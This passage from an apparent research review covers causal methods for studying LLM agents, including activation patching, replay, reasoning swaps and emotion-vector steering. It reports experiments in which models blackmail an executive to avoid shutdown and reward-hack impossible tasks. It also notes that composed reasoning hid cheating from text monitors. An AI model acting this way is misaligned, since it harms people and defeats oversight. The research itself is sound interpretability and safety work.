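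Now suppose cached activations from the edited call also make the agent less careful later, which adds 0.05 to the probability of failure after either action. The probability of failure in the edited runs rises to $0.6 \times 0.85 + 0.4 \times 0.35 = 0.65$. The total effect is 0.25 and the fixed-history effect is 0.05.

If the extra harm depends on the first action, the fixed-history effect also depends on whether the histories come from edited or unedited runs. Suppose the cached activations add 0.10 to the failure rate, but only after a risky action. The total effect is then 0.26. Of the unedited runs, 20% include the risky action, so fixing their histories gives an effect of $0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.02$. Of the edited runs, 60% include it, so fixing theirs gives $0.6 \times 0.10 = 0.06$. The difference is an interaction effect, like the one that makes denoising and noising results differ within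 a single call.

### When one-step results mislead

Experiments that edit an agent's text show how much these quantities can differ. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) studied an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. In one example, the agent had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. One passage named Linda Lingle as that governor without giving her party, so a model that read only this passage could not answer. But the agent used her name in its next search and found her party.

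They measured the usefulness of 23,322 documents both by giving each one to a model on its own and by deleting it from the agent's run and replaying everything that followed. The two measures were nearly unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.026. Some of this disagreement may be noise, because a model can vary slightly between replays even at temperature 0, and they counted any net change for the worse after a deletion as evidence that the document had helped. The Lingle case still shows why testing a document on its own can miss its main effect.

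In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied small models that repeat a tool call after seeing it fail, and applied the same changes to fixed histories and to free runs. Gumaan created the failed calls in the fixed histories by introducing errors into correct calls. The failed call was the models' most probable response in 19% of cases when the prompt contained it, and in none when it did not. Although this result suggests that deleting failed calls from the prompt would help, doing so in free runs of Qwen2.5-0.5B raised the share of failed calls that repeated an earlier one from 31% to 80%. In those runs the model had made the mistakes itself, so deleting a failed call restored the prompt that had produced it, and the model, which always picked the most probable token, made the same mistake again.

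An instruction not to repeat failed calls produced a different pattern. It hardly changed the probability of repetition in the fixed histories and had no clear effect on repetition in free runs, but the success rate rose from 42% to 58%. A fixed-history test of repetition could not have revealed this gain. Gumaan does not try to explain it because there were only 24 tasks.

Overall performance can also differ between recorded histories and a model's own runs. In *Where to Look* (2026), a model that moves towards a target viewpoint chose the expert's action in 72.1% of recorded situations but completed only 9.4% of its own runs, which took about 30 decisions each. *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents* (2026) reports that fine-tuning improved predictions of the next action, but no model completed a customer-support task that required tools. That test accepted only the exact reference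 tool calls, so it may have rejected some valid solutions. Both comparisons are reasons not to extrapolate from recorded histories to runs, although neither measures the effect of an activation edit.

### One edit or an edit at every step

The effect of a repeated edit is generally not the sum of the effects of single edits. Suppose the database agent has two independent opportunities to take a risky action, and an edit at either one raises the probability of taking it there from 0.2 to 0.6. The probability of at least one risky action is 0.36 without edits, 0.68 with one edit and 0.84 with two. The first edit adds 0.32 and the second adds 0.16.

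An agent can also undo a one-off change. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) removed single sentences from models' written reasoning in a scenario that tempts them into blackmail, and generated the rest 100 times for each sentence. The removed idea often reappeared later, and all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important. When they considered only continuations in which the idea stayed absent, sentences that planned the blackmail seemed more important than the others. This comes closer to the effect of a lasting removal, though it may also select continuations that were less likely to end in blackmail for other reasons.

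A single edit can last longer in a model whose hidden state persists. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) describes one edit to the recurrent state of a learned simulator, which then ran for 12 steps on its own. A language model agent has no such state between calls except a reused cache, so researchers usually have to repeat an edit to make its effect last.

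Repeated steering can cause side effects that a one-step test would miss. In a nine-turn test with Llama-3.3-70B, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that the share of repeated short phrases within a response rose from about 4% to 18% under one steering method but stayed stable under another. If a steered agent fails a long task, the researcher needs to check whether the failure came from the intended change or from deterioration in the text.

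### Treatments and mediators that change over time

Doctors often adjust the next dose of a treatment according to how the patient has responded. In 1986, the epidemiologist James Robins laid the foundations for analysing such treatments. Fresh and Shin explain that, in this tradition, a causal effect is a comparison between rules that govern a whole sequence of actions. "Edit every call" and "never edit" are two such rules.

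Long sequences allow too many treatment rules to compare them all. *Dynamic Causal Mediation Analysis for Intensive Longitudinal Data* (Qian, 2025) therefore uses what it calls an excursion, which changes the treatment at one time and keeps the usual policy at all others. One application is HeartSteps, a 42-day study in which a phone app randomized, five times a day, whether to suggest physical activity. The mediator is the number of steps a person takes in the next 30 minutes, and the outcome is their long-term activity.

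Let $\theta_t^{ab}$ be the average outcome if the treatment at time $t$ is $a$, but the mediator immediately after it takes the value it would have had under treatment $b$. With 1 for treatment and 0 for none, the total effect splits into

$$\theta_t^{11} - \theta_t^{00} = (\theta_t^{11} - \theta_t^{10}) + (\theta_t^{10} - \theta_t^{00}).$$

The first bracket is the effect through the immediate mediator, and the second is the effect through all other routes, including those through later mediators. In the database example, the treatment is the edit and the mediator is the first action. With the extra harm of 0.05 after either action, $\theta^{11} = 0.65$, $\theta^{10} = 0.45$ and $\theta^{00} = 0.40$. The effect through the first action is 0.20 and the remainder is 0.05, the same as in the fixed-history test.

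Effects that pass through mediators later in the run are harder to isolate. Suppose a researcher edits step 1 and wants to know how much of the effect on failure passes through an activation at step 5. The edit may lead the agent to delete a backup at step 2. The deletion makes failure more likely by itself, and the resulting error messages also change the activation at step 5. Comparing runs with high and low activations therefore mixes the activation's effect on failure with the deletion's. Comparing only runs with the same action at step 2 removes this distortion, but it also removes any influence the edit has on the activation through the deletion.

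Statisticians call this treatment-induced confounding. In *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis*, Fernandes Machado, Voitsitska and colleagues (2026) note that standard mediation analysis assumes, among other things, that there is no such confounding, and that randomising the treatment does not guarantee this. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) claim only associations because of a related problem. Their system chooses a sequence of reasoning templates, and each choice depends on the earlier ones, so a template's association with good results may reflect what came before it.

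It is sometimes more useful to divide an effect between the agent's later decisions and the environment than to isolate one activation. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, proved that

$$\text{total effect} = \text{effect through later actions} - \text{state effect of the reverse change}.$$

For the last term, they start with the alternative action, keep the later actions that would follow it, and switch only the first action back. This isolates the first action's effect through the environment. In a simulation of a clinician and an AI system treating sepsis, giving vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) instead of mechanical ventilation at step 10 would have raised the probability of success by 0.82. Of that increase, 0.374 came through later decisions and 0.446 through the patient's condition.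 The method requires a known simulator and assumptions about how chance works in it. Keeping the later actions fixed may also make little sense in a coding task, because switching the first action could remove a file that a later action edits.

### What exact replay can and cannot solve

With exact replay of the model and the environment, a researcher can observe the same agent at the same moment both with and without an edit, which no doctor can do with a patient. The two runs are identical up to the edit, so no hidden difference can explain the result. The researcher can also save the activation at step 5 of the edited run and insert it into the unedited run, where the backup still exists. This measures the effect of changing the activation without changing the backup, and without assuming that treatment-induced confounding is absent.

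The inserted activation still comes from a different history. The two prompts may differ in length, so token positions may not match, and the activation may encode an error message that the unedited run never produced. Inserting the unedited run's activation into the edited run can also give a different result from the opposite insertion, because the activation may interact with the missing backup. Replay makes both measurements possible, but the researcher has to choose the one that fits the question.

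Many agents cannot be replayed exactly. Shah (2026) explains in *Causal Agent Replay* that hosted models vary even at temperature 0, because the order of arithmetic operations depends on what else the server is processing. A single local model with a fixed seed did replay exactly. The environment also has to return to its earlier state. According to *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a record of the text cannot restore hidden state or undo irreversible operations and changes in external services. Live websites, such as those in the study by Aghzal and colleagues, may change between attempts, and a user cannot forget a message they have already read. A simulated user can be reset, but the result then describes an agent that talks to simulated users.

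Researchers can still measure the total effect in these settings by randomly assigning the edit to some of many fresh runs and comparing the average outcomes. Dividing that effect among later mediators requires assumptions about common causes, as it does in medicine.

### Branching from a saved state

In the most direct design, the researcher saves a run just before the edit and continues it in several branches: one with the edit, one without it and one with a matched null. The saved state has to include the exact tokens, the files and databases, and the cache if the server will reuse it. Before looking at any effect, the researcher should check that an unedited copy behaves like the original. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (Khadangi, 2026), a paper on consciousness, reports that copied model states behaved identically under matched randomness. A similar check helped Zavattari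 and colleagues find a bug that appended the word "user" to some replies, which made the unedited model look worse than it was and every edit look better.

One continuation per branch is rarely enough to estimate an effect. In the database example, running 100 continuations of each branch would give a 95% interval of about ±0.14 around the total effect of 0.20. Measuring the direct effect of 0.05 to within ±0.05 would require about 750 continuations per branch. These intervals apply to one saved state, so estimating effects across tasks still requires more tasks, however many continuations are run.

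The unedited branch must also be regenerated. Shah's method for finding the step that caused a failure regenerates the run from each step onwards and compares the failure rate with the observed run. Because this also regenerates all later steps, an irrelevant early step can appear to have an effect. Suppose the database agent greets the user, takes the risky action and fails. Regenerating the run from the greeting onwards, without edits, gives a failure rate of 40%, compared with 100% for the observed run. But keeping the greeting and regenerating the rest also gives 40%, so the greeting had no effect. Keeping the risky action as well gives 80%, so that action raised the probability of failure by 40 percentage points. Shah instead looks for the last step at which regeneration still makes a detectable difference.

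### Shared seeds

Using the same random numbers in both branches can reduce noise. Suppose a computer draws a number between 0 and 1, and the agent takes the risky action if the number is below 0.2 without the edit or below 0.6 with it. If both branches use the same number, the edit causes a risky action in 40% of pairs and never prevents one. With independent numbers, it appears to cause a risky action in 48% of pairs and prevent one in 8%. The average effect is 0.40 either way, but sharing numbers reduces the variance of the difference from 0.40 to 0.24, so the researcher needs 40% fewer pairs for the same precision.

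For text, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, add a random number to the logit of every token and pick the token with the highest sum:

$$w_t = \arg\max_w\left[\text{logit}_t(w) + U_t(w)\right].$$

If a sampler adds independent Gumbel noise $U$ to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total, it reproduces the model's usual probabilities. The method infers which noise values could have produced an observed text and reuses them after an intervention. In an example from *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024), the model picked token A when its probability was 0.6. If an intervention raises that probability to 0.7, the method picks A again.

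Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of generating randomness would give the same probabilities but different pairs of texts. Claims about what would have happened in one run therefore depend on an assumption that we cannot test from the model's outputs, while average effects do not. Pona and colleagues point out that, for agents, the same option can also mean different things in different situations. In a text game, option 2 might mean hiding from a bear in one situation and confronting a lion in another. Reusing the random numbers favours option 2 in both, although the consistent choice would be to stay cautious. Reusing random numbers is therefore most useful immediately after the edit, before the two branches reach different situations.

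### Random timing and forced continuations

An edit that matters early in a run may be harmless later. A researcher can test this by choosing the step at random, as HeartSteps did with its suggestions. HeartSteps also ruled out times when a suggestion would be inappropriate, such as when a participant was driving. Similarly, a researcher might allow edits to an agent only at steps where a tool call is possible. The random choice should not depend on how the run turns out, since the edit can change how many steps follow. If a run can receive several edits, the estimated effect of each one applies to an agent that also receives the others. Limiting each run to one edit gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of a single edit.

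With a forced common continuation, the researcher feeds the same text to both versions and compares the probabilities they assign to each next token. Loos and Eberle used this method to find which cached tokens carried a behaviour. For several behaviours, much of the change came from a few tokens in the system prompt and the chat template, which a scaffold typically repeats in every call. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) similarly uses forced readouts to reduce sampling noise after overwriting one step of reasoning that happens in activations instead of text.

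Forcing the text prevents the edit from acting through the agent's own words, so the comparison can detect a small influence of the cache that sampling would hide, but it cannot measure the total effect. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), which concerns models that infer an agent's goals, makes the same distinction between editing an inferred mental state on a recorded path and simulating a new future from that point. The choice of text may also affect the result, because the unedited model might almost never write a continuation taken from the edited run. Repeating the comparison with text from each run would show whether it does.

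## Testing the causal role of written reasoning and notes

Many agents write out their reasoning before each action, and some scaffolds keep that text in the prompt for later steps. Written reasoning may therefore mediate between what an agent has seen and what it does next. Researchers can replace this text and let the model continue, often without access to the model's weights.

An agent's written reasoning may carry out computation that its decision needs, because each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers. The text may also store conclusions for later steps. Or the action may already be determined before the reasoning is written, in which case the text doesn't affect it. A sentence such as "beta.log is locked, so I should leave it" is consistent with all three possibilities, so researchers have to change the text to tell them apart.

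### A task with changing locks

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) built a small file system with three log files and a report, each either locked or unlocked. The agent issues one command per turn, for up to eight turns. It has to move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. The first observation shows which files are locked. After commands two, four and six, a simulated background process toggles one randomly chosen lock. An announcement tells the agent which file changed, but not whether it is now locked. For example, if beta.log starts locked and is toggled once, the agent has to work out that it is now unlocked.

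The agents ran on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, two small open models that can either reason before a command or write the command directly. Mouseli and Moayedi switched reasoning on or off and separately varied how much of the agent's earlier text stayed in the prompt. The prompt always kept earlier observations and commands, so the agent could work out which files were locked. The violation rate is the share of attempts to move or delete a file in the log folder that targeted a locked file.

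| Reasons before each action | Earlier text in the prompt | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-8B, sixteen turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Commands | 22.8% | 15.2% | 28.5% |
| Yes | Commands | 1.9% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Yes | Commands and short notes | 2.3% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Yes | Commands, notes and full reasoning | 1.4% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

For Qwen3-8B, generating reasoning lowered the violation rate from 22.8% to 1.9%. Retaining the reasoning lowered it by another 0.5 percentage points, with an interval that includes zero. The agent's success rate rose from 44% to about 75%, so it was not avoiding violations by avoiding the task. Qwen3.5-9B showed the same ordering less clearly. Retention raised its success rate from 53% to 65% but barely changed its violation rate. In sixteen-turn runs with seven toggles, retaining the full reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate by 2.8 points, with an interval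 from 0.6 to 5.1.

### Notes as a backup for reasoning

These runs leave out one combination, an agent that can read earlier reasoning but does not reason itself, because such an agent would never have written any. To create it, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved decisions per model from runs with full reasoning and rebuilt each prompt with different amounts of the earlier text. Keeping all of that text cut Qwen3-8B's violations from 5.25 to 1.25 per 100 decisions when the model did not reason about the current decision, and from 0.5 to 0 when it did.

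Retained text therefore prevented 4.0 violations per 100 decisions when the agent did not currently reason and 0.5 when it did. This interaction of −3.5 resembles one attention head backing up another. Part of it is a floor effect, because an agent that reasons has few violations left to prevent. Retained text and current reasoning also work differently. With retained text but no current reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B safely moved log files only 24 times, compared with 67 when it reasoned without retained text, so it avoided violations partly by doing less.

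Notes can also go out of date. Mouseli and Moayedi selected 75 decisions per model where an earlier note correctly described a log file as unlocked. They then compared the model's next command with and without a new announcement that the file's lock had toggled.

| Qwen3-8B, with its notes in the prompt | Moves the file, no toggle | Moves the file after the toggle locks it |
|---|---|---|
| Without current reasoning | 36 of 75 | 31 of 75 |
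| With current reasoning | 52 of 75 | 21 of 75 |

Without current reasoning, the agent hardly responded to the toggle. It moved the newly locked file more often when the prompt included its notes than when the prompt contained commands alone, where it did so in only 10 cases. With current reasoning, the agent did respond to the toggle, but it still made 21 errors, all involving files that had already been toggled before. In a rerun, numbering the announcements halved these errors from 26 to 13, so the model probably confused the new toggle with an old one.

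The effect of keeping earlier reasoning differs on other tasks. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping it raised scores on multi-turn tool calling by about 3 to 5% for Qwen3-8B and a smaller related model. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) reports that keeping it lowered average results in three of four dialogue tasks. In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept the early reasoning of successful runs, deleted all later reasoning and left the actions and observations unchanged. The number of later actions the model could reproduce from the early reasoning varied from only the next one to several.

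Reasoning can act as a stored note only if later prompts include it, which depends on the scaffold and the provider. According to *Think or Remember* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 drops reasoning from earlier turns by default, while Claude Opus 4.5 keeps it. The same edit to a reasoning trace could therefore disappear after one turn or stay in the prompt for the rest of the run, depending on the model.

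### What the reasoning has to contain

The large benefit of generating reasoning could come from the extra passes through the network, from having relevant text in the prompt, or from what the text says about this particular history. To separate these explanations, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved prompts per model and changed only what came before the next command.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B, violations / attempts | Qwen3.5-9B, violations / attempts |
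|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 / 43 | 21 / 52 |
| As many dots as the model's own reasoning has tokens | 27 / 58 | 21 / 53 |
| Reasoning written for another history | 23 / 28 | 10 / 25 |
| Accurate table of all locks and locations | 32 / 101 | 20 / 128 |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 / 52 | 2 / 46 |

Dots matched in length to the written reasoning did not help, so extra forward passes alone do not explain the reasoning's benefit. Reasoning from another history did not make attempts safer either, though it was fluent and concerned the same task.

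More surprisingly, the accurate table lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 49% to 32% but raised the number of violations from 21 to 32, because the model issued 148 move commands instead of 79 and checked a file's lock 18 times instead of 155. The intervention changed the number of attempts, so the rate and the count moved in opposite directions. On either measure, correct information about the locks helped much less than the model's own reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi conclude that models also use reasoning to work out which commands the rules allow in a given state. The unfamiliar format may also have made the table less useful, since neither model normally writes one before a command.

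### Swapping reasoning between histories

For a sharper test, Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of prompts that differed only in the opening lock value of one log file, which nothing later in the history changed or mentioned. The model wrote separate reasoning for each version. They then combined each history with each piece of reasoning and recorded whether the most probable next command moved the file. Qwen3-8B gave these results on 114 pairs:

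| File in the history | Reasoning written for | Pairs in which the agent moves the file | Average log-probability of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Locked version | 0 | −29.3 |
| Locked | Unlocked version | 43 | −13.6 |
| Unlocked | Locked version | at most 2 | −21.8 |
| Unlocked | Unlocked version | 45 | −12.1 |

The four rows allow a full mediation analysis, with the lock as the treatment and the reasoning as the mediator. Unlocking the file and letting the model reason about it adds 45 moves. Swapping only the reasoning adds 43, and changing only the history adds at most 2. The total effect on the log-probabilities is 17.2, with 15.7 from the reasoning alone, 7.5 from the history alone, and −6.0 from their interaction. The history therefore influences the model, but usually not enough to change its command.

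Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs after the same swap. These pairs could have been unusual because they excluded prompts where the original agent had acted on the file. A new set without that restriction gave similar results. Qwen3-8B made unsafe moves in 59 of 122 pairs, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 155 of 303.

The models differed when the file's lock had toggled once since the opening observation:

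| Reasoning before the command | Qwen3-8B moves the file, now locked / now unlocked | Qwen3.5-9B moves the file, now locked / now unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 / 4 of 122 | 98 / 13 of 303 |
| Own | 4 / 37 | 7 / 12 |
| Written for the other version | 39 / 4 | 12 / 7 |

Qwen3-8B again followed the supplied reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the swap changed little. A swap can test only content that differs between the two traces, and with its own reasoning this model moved the file about equally often in both versions, so there was almost no difference to transfer. The result therefore does not show that its reasoning had no effect on its actions. Reasoning reduced its unsafe moves from 98 to 7.

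Changing individual statements had much less effect than swapping everything. Mouseli and Moayedi reversed only the explicit statements about whether the file was locked in the model's own reasoning. No edited trace led either model to move a locked file, although in Qwen3-8B the edit produced 28% of the full swap's increase in the log-probability of the move. One edited trace listed alpha.log as unlocked but kept its old conclusion, "don't touch", and the agent left the file alone. Because the edit came after the model had written its plan, it measures a statement's effect while the conclusions stay fixed, not what the model would have concluded from that statement.

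A hint can also influence a model's answer through written reasoning that never mentions the hint. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer and selected 40 traces that ended in that answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first sentences of each trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish 100 times. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual rather than a jump at one sentence. In mediation analysis, this is an indirect effect of the hint through the text. The size of the effect is uncertain because any trace that ends in a wrong answer may push the model towards that answer, even if the trace was written without a hint. Repeating the test with traces that reached the same answer without a hint would show how much of the rise is due to the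 hint.

### Why an agent's answer may not reveal what it acts on

A researcher might try to learn what an agent believes by asking it. Mouseli and Moayedi asked models whether a given file was currently locked. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's answers were nearly perfect (AUROC 0.99) when the last written value was still current. When later toggles had made that value wrong, the AUROC fell to 0.28, which means the answers favoured the outdated value.

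Outdated beliefs account for few of the violations. When Qwen3-8B ran without reasoning, 106 of its 112 violations on log files involved a file whose last written value, "locked", was still correct. In these cases, the agent tried to move or delete a file that it would probably have correctly described as locked.

Mouseli and Moayedi used activation patching on two versions of a history, one with a locked file and one with an unlocked file. They followed each version with either the question or the marker that introduces a command. They then copied activations from the locked version into the unlocked version, at one layer and one group of token positions at a time, and measured how much of the difference in output each copy recovered.

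| Output | Patched positions | Qwen3-8B, highest recovery in middle layers | Qwen3.5-9B, highest recovery in middle layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | History other than the stated lock | 57% | 39% |
| Answer | History other than the stated lock | 19% | 6% |
| Answer | The question itself | 72% | 75% |

Some of this contrast follows from the design, because the question's tokens do not exist when the agent acts. The same is true whenever someone interviews an agent. The question starts a computation at new token positions, and the result may differ from whatever causes the action. In a related test at the last token of the prompt, directions that shifted the answer recovered at most 2% of the difference in the action.

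An agent's answer is therefore evidence about what the model can report when asked. To treat it as the belief that caused an action, a researcher has to show that changing the information the answer depends on also changes the action. These patching tests cover only commands written without reasoning, so they do not show whether answers and actions would agree better if the model reasoned first.

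### Regenerating a sentence instead of editing it

Swapping a whole trace does not show which sentences matter. In the maze that Okcu and colleagues studied, the model's preferred move typically settled about halfway through its reasoning, with a median of 524 tokens left. Text added at that stage can still change the move, even if the remaining tokens may have no effect on it. When the model's eventual move already had a probability of at least 0.95, adding a sentence that called the second-choice move correct changed the preferred move in 62.5% of cases. Across all cases, a neutral sentence changed it 9.6% of the time. This shows that text can control the move, but it does not show that the model's own later sentences usually do, because the added sentence practically gives the model the answer.

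Resampling measures the importance of sentences that the model wrote itself. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied it to a 14-billion-parameter model's solutions to ten hard maths problems. For each sentence $S$, they returned to the point just before it and had the model continue 100 times. They kept the continuations that began with a sentence $T$ of different meaning and compared the final answers $A'$ with the answers $A$ that followed $S$:

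$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\left[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\ \Vert\ p(A)\,\right].$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero if the two distributions of answers are the same and grows as they diverge. Bogdan and colleagues also used a simpler measure, in which they forced the model to answer just before the sentence and again just after it. Calculations mattered most by this measure, while planning and expressions of doubt, such as backtracking, mattered most when they resampled.

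The file-lock task can illustrate the difference. Suppose an agent writes that a toggle has locked gamma.log. It moves the file half the time if forced to act just before writing this sentence, and never if forced to act just after. But if almost every regenerated trace reaches the same conclusion a little later, the sentence hardly affects the final action. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that a strong model evaluating a logical expression may recover the right answer from any resampled step. In that case, a low score means the model could do without one particular sentence, though it may still need to reason.

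Resampling measures a total effect, because everything after the sentence can change. Bogdan and colleagues estimated direct effects by keeping the text fixed and blocking later tokens from attending to a sentence. The resulting scores for pairs of sentences had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the resampling scores. Noise probably lowers that figure, but the two methods also measure different effects.

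Macar and colleagues used repeated resampling to test whether a stated motive causes an action. In their blackmail scenario, an AI assistant learns from company emails that a manager who is having an affair plans to shut it down. Sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, and the outcomes hardly changed when the idea stayed absent. These sentences may therefore accompany the decision without causing it. But the emails about the shutdown remained in the prompt, so the motive could still have influenced the decision through sentences about the plan or without appearing in the text at all.

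### When edited and resampled text disagree

Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They wrote some by hand or took them from other traces, and selected others from continuations resampled from the model at that point. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces changed the blackmail rate little on average, while resampled ones had much larger effects and eliminated blackmail for some targets.

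The model has only the text and the activations it computes from that text, so the same words in the same place have the same effect whoever wrote them. The two methods give different results because they insert different words. A handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" may not refer to anything in particular, whereas a resampled expression of doubt usually responds to the preceding idea. Macar and colleagues matched sentences by approximate meaning, so the resampled ones may also have contained more specific objections. Using token probabilities to help select foreign sentences did not eliminate the difference in results.

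Resampled text is not always better than handwritten text. In the blackmail scenario, the model continued as if nothing had happened after 24.5% of handwritten insertions and 11.4% of resampled ones. In maths problems, it did so after 9.2% of handwritten insertions and 32.3% of resampled ones. This may be because a correction to a calculation makes sense wherever it comes from, while doubt about a plan depends more on context. A single continuation can also mislead. In one example, the same resampled sentence after the same text led to a new plan in one continuation and had no effect in another.

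The swap experiments are also limited because transplanted reasoning may be unlike anything the model would write in that situation. Qwen3-8B would rarely, if ever, describe an unchanged locked file as unlocked, so the 43 unsafe moves show how it acts on wrong reasoning, not how often it goes wrong by itself. Some models also recognise inserted text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35% of inserted passages that contradicted its preferences, and that models often drifted back to their usual answer without mentioning the insertion. When inserted text has little effect, the model may therefore be resisting the edit rather than acting independently of its reasoning.

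Resampling avoids this problem but can test only what the model sometimes writes. If an agent never questions a plan, a researcher who wants to know what effect doubt would have has to insert it. Inserting foreign text is also the right test when the concern is that an attacker or a faulty tool could alter an agent's notes.

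## Causal claims about emotions, test awareness and deception in agents

An agent's written reasoning can omit what drives its actions, so some researchers look for the causes of blackmail, cheating and deception in its activations. They name the directions they find there after human states, such as desperation or the suspicion of being tested. Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic does not publish the models' weights, so outside researchers can repeat the experiments only on other models.

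### How Anthropic built its emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion. They then fed the stories back through the model and averaged the residual stream from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If $\bar{h}_e$ is the average for emotion $e$ and $\bar{h}$ is the average across all emotions, the vector is

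$$v_e = (I - P)(\bar{h}_e - \bar{h}).$$

$P$ projects activations onto the directions in which they vary most on emotionally neutral text, using enough directions to account for half of the variation. Multiplying by $I - P$ removes those directions. Most of the analyses used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

Averaging over many topics removes much of the detail specific to any one story, but it leaves in features that desperate stories tend to share, such as deadlines, debts and a lack of options. Through the model's output weights, the "desperate" vector promotes the tokens "urgent" and "bankrupt" as well as "desperate". However, the vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. When a user reported taking Tylenol, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to a dangerous level, with the rest of the prompt unchanged.

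The first causal test concerned the model's preferences among 64 activities. The model chose between them in all 4,032 ordered pairs, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. They then steered the model on the tokens describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points turns an even choice into a 77% preference.

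Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering with a vector correlated at 0.85 with how well that vector's activation predicted preferences without steering. This is better evidence of specificity than a comparison with one random vector, because the vectors serve as controls for one another. However, the edits were large, at half the average length of the activations, and spanned several layers. Adding the "hostile" vector to a description may also change what the activity seems to involve, as well as how much the model favours it.

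### "Desperate" and "calm" steering in agent scenarios

The blackmail test resembles the one that Macar and colleagues used. The model is an email assistant called Alex, and the manager having an affair is a company executive. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the paper, reports that an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of cases across a set of such scenarios. The released version rarely does so.

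Steering with the "desperate" vector raised the blackmail rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. Other emotions had less predictable effects. Moderate steering with "anger" increased blackmail, but strong steering made the model expose the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Weakening the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail.

A second set of scenarios tested reward hacking, or passing the tests for a task without doing the task. The model was given impossible requirements, such as summing a list of numbers within a time limit too short for any general solution. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure, peaked when the model considered a shortcut, and subsided once the shortcut passed the tests. As Anthropic increased the strength of this vector, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5% to about 70%, while steering with the "calm" vector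 reduced the rate.

The model's text did not reliably reflect these effects. Steering away from "calm" produced cheating with outbursts in capital letters. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical, so someone monitoring only the text for signs of distress would have missed those cases.

### Is desperation the cause?

These experiments show that pushing activations along the "desperate" direction makes blackmail and cheating more common in the tested scenarios. The claim that the agent cheats because it is desperate also implies that the direction encodes desperation, rather than something that often accompanies it, and that the direction's ordinary activity contributes to cheating when nobody steers the model.

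Mediation analysis could test whether a task's impossibility leads to cheating partly through the "desperate" direction. A researcher could pair each impossible task with a similarly worded solvable one, then set the activation along this direction during the impossible task to its value during the solvable one. If the model then cheated less, some of the effect of impossibility would pass through the direction. Steering towards "calm" would not test this, because it adds a new influence instead of removing the one under study.

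Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, regardless of whose it is. In the blackmail scenario, the "desperate" vector was active when the model read the executive's pleas for secrecy, and later when Alex reasoned about having seven minutes left. The researchers found no activity that persistently represents the assistant's own emotional state, although the model can retrieve earlier emotional content at later tokens through attention. An edit applied to the email tokens may therefore change how the model interprets the executive as well as how Alex responds.

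Experiments on open models have given mixed results. *Gemotions* replicates the blackmail test on Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in 86% of runs without steering. Steering towards "desperate" gave 89%, towards "calm" 82% and away from "calm" 91%. These differences are in the expected directions, but distinguishing 89% from 86% would take roughly 900 runs per condition. In *Emotion and authorization steering both move cheat trained*, the much smaller Gemma-2-2B cheated on a coding task in 26% of runs. Steering it towards "calm" and "confident" together raised the rate to 44%, and steering the other way lowered it to 4%.

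That reversal could come from the "confident" part of the vector, the scenario or the model, but it still counts against a general rule that calm prevents cheating. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* reports that Gemma 3 12B chose blackmail about two-thirds of the time on a single prompt. Steering with a "desperate versus calm" direction worked, while a direction that predicted the model's decision was hard to steer with.

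### Suppressing the suspicion of a test

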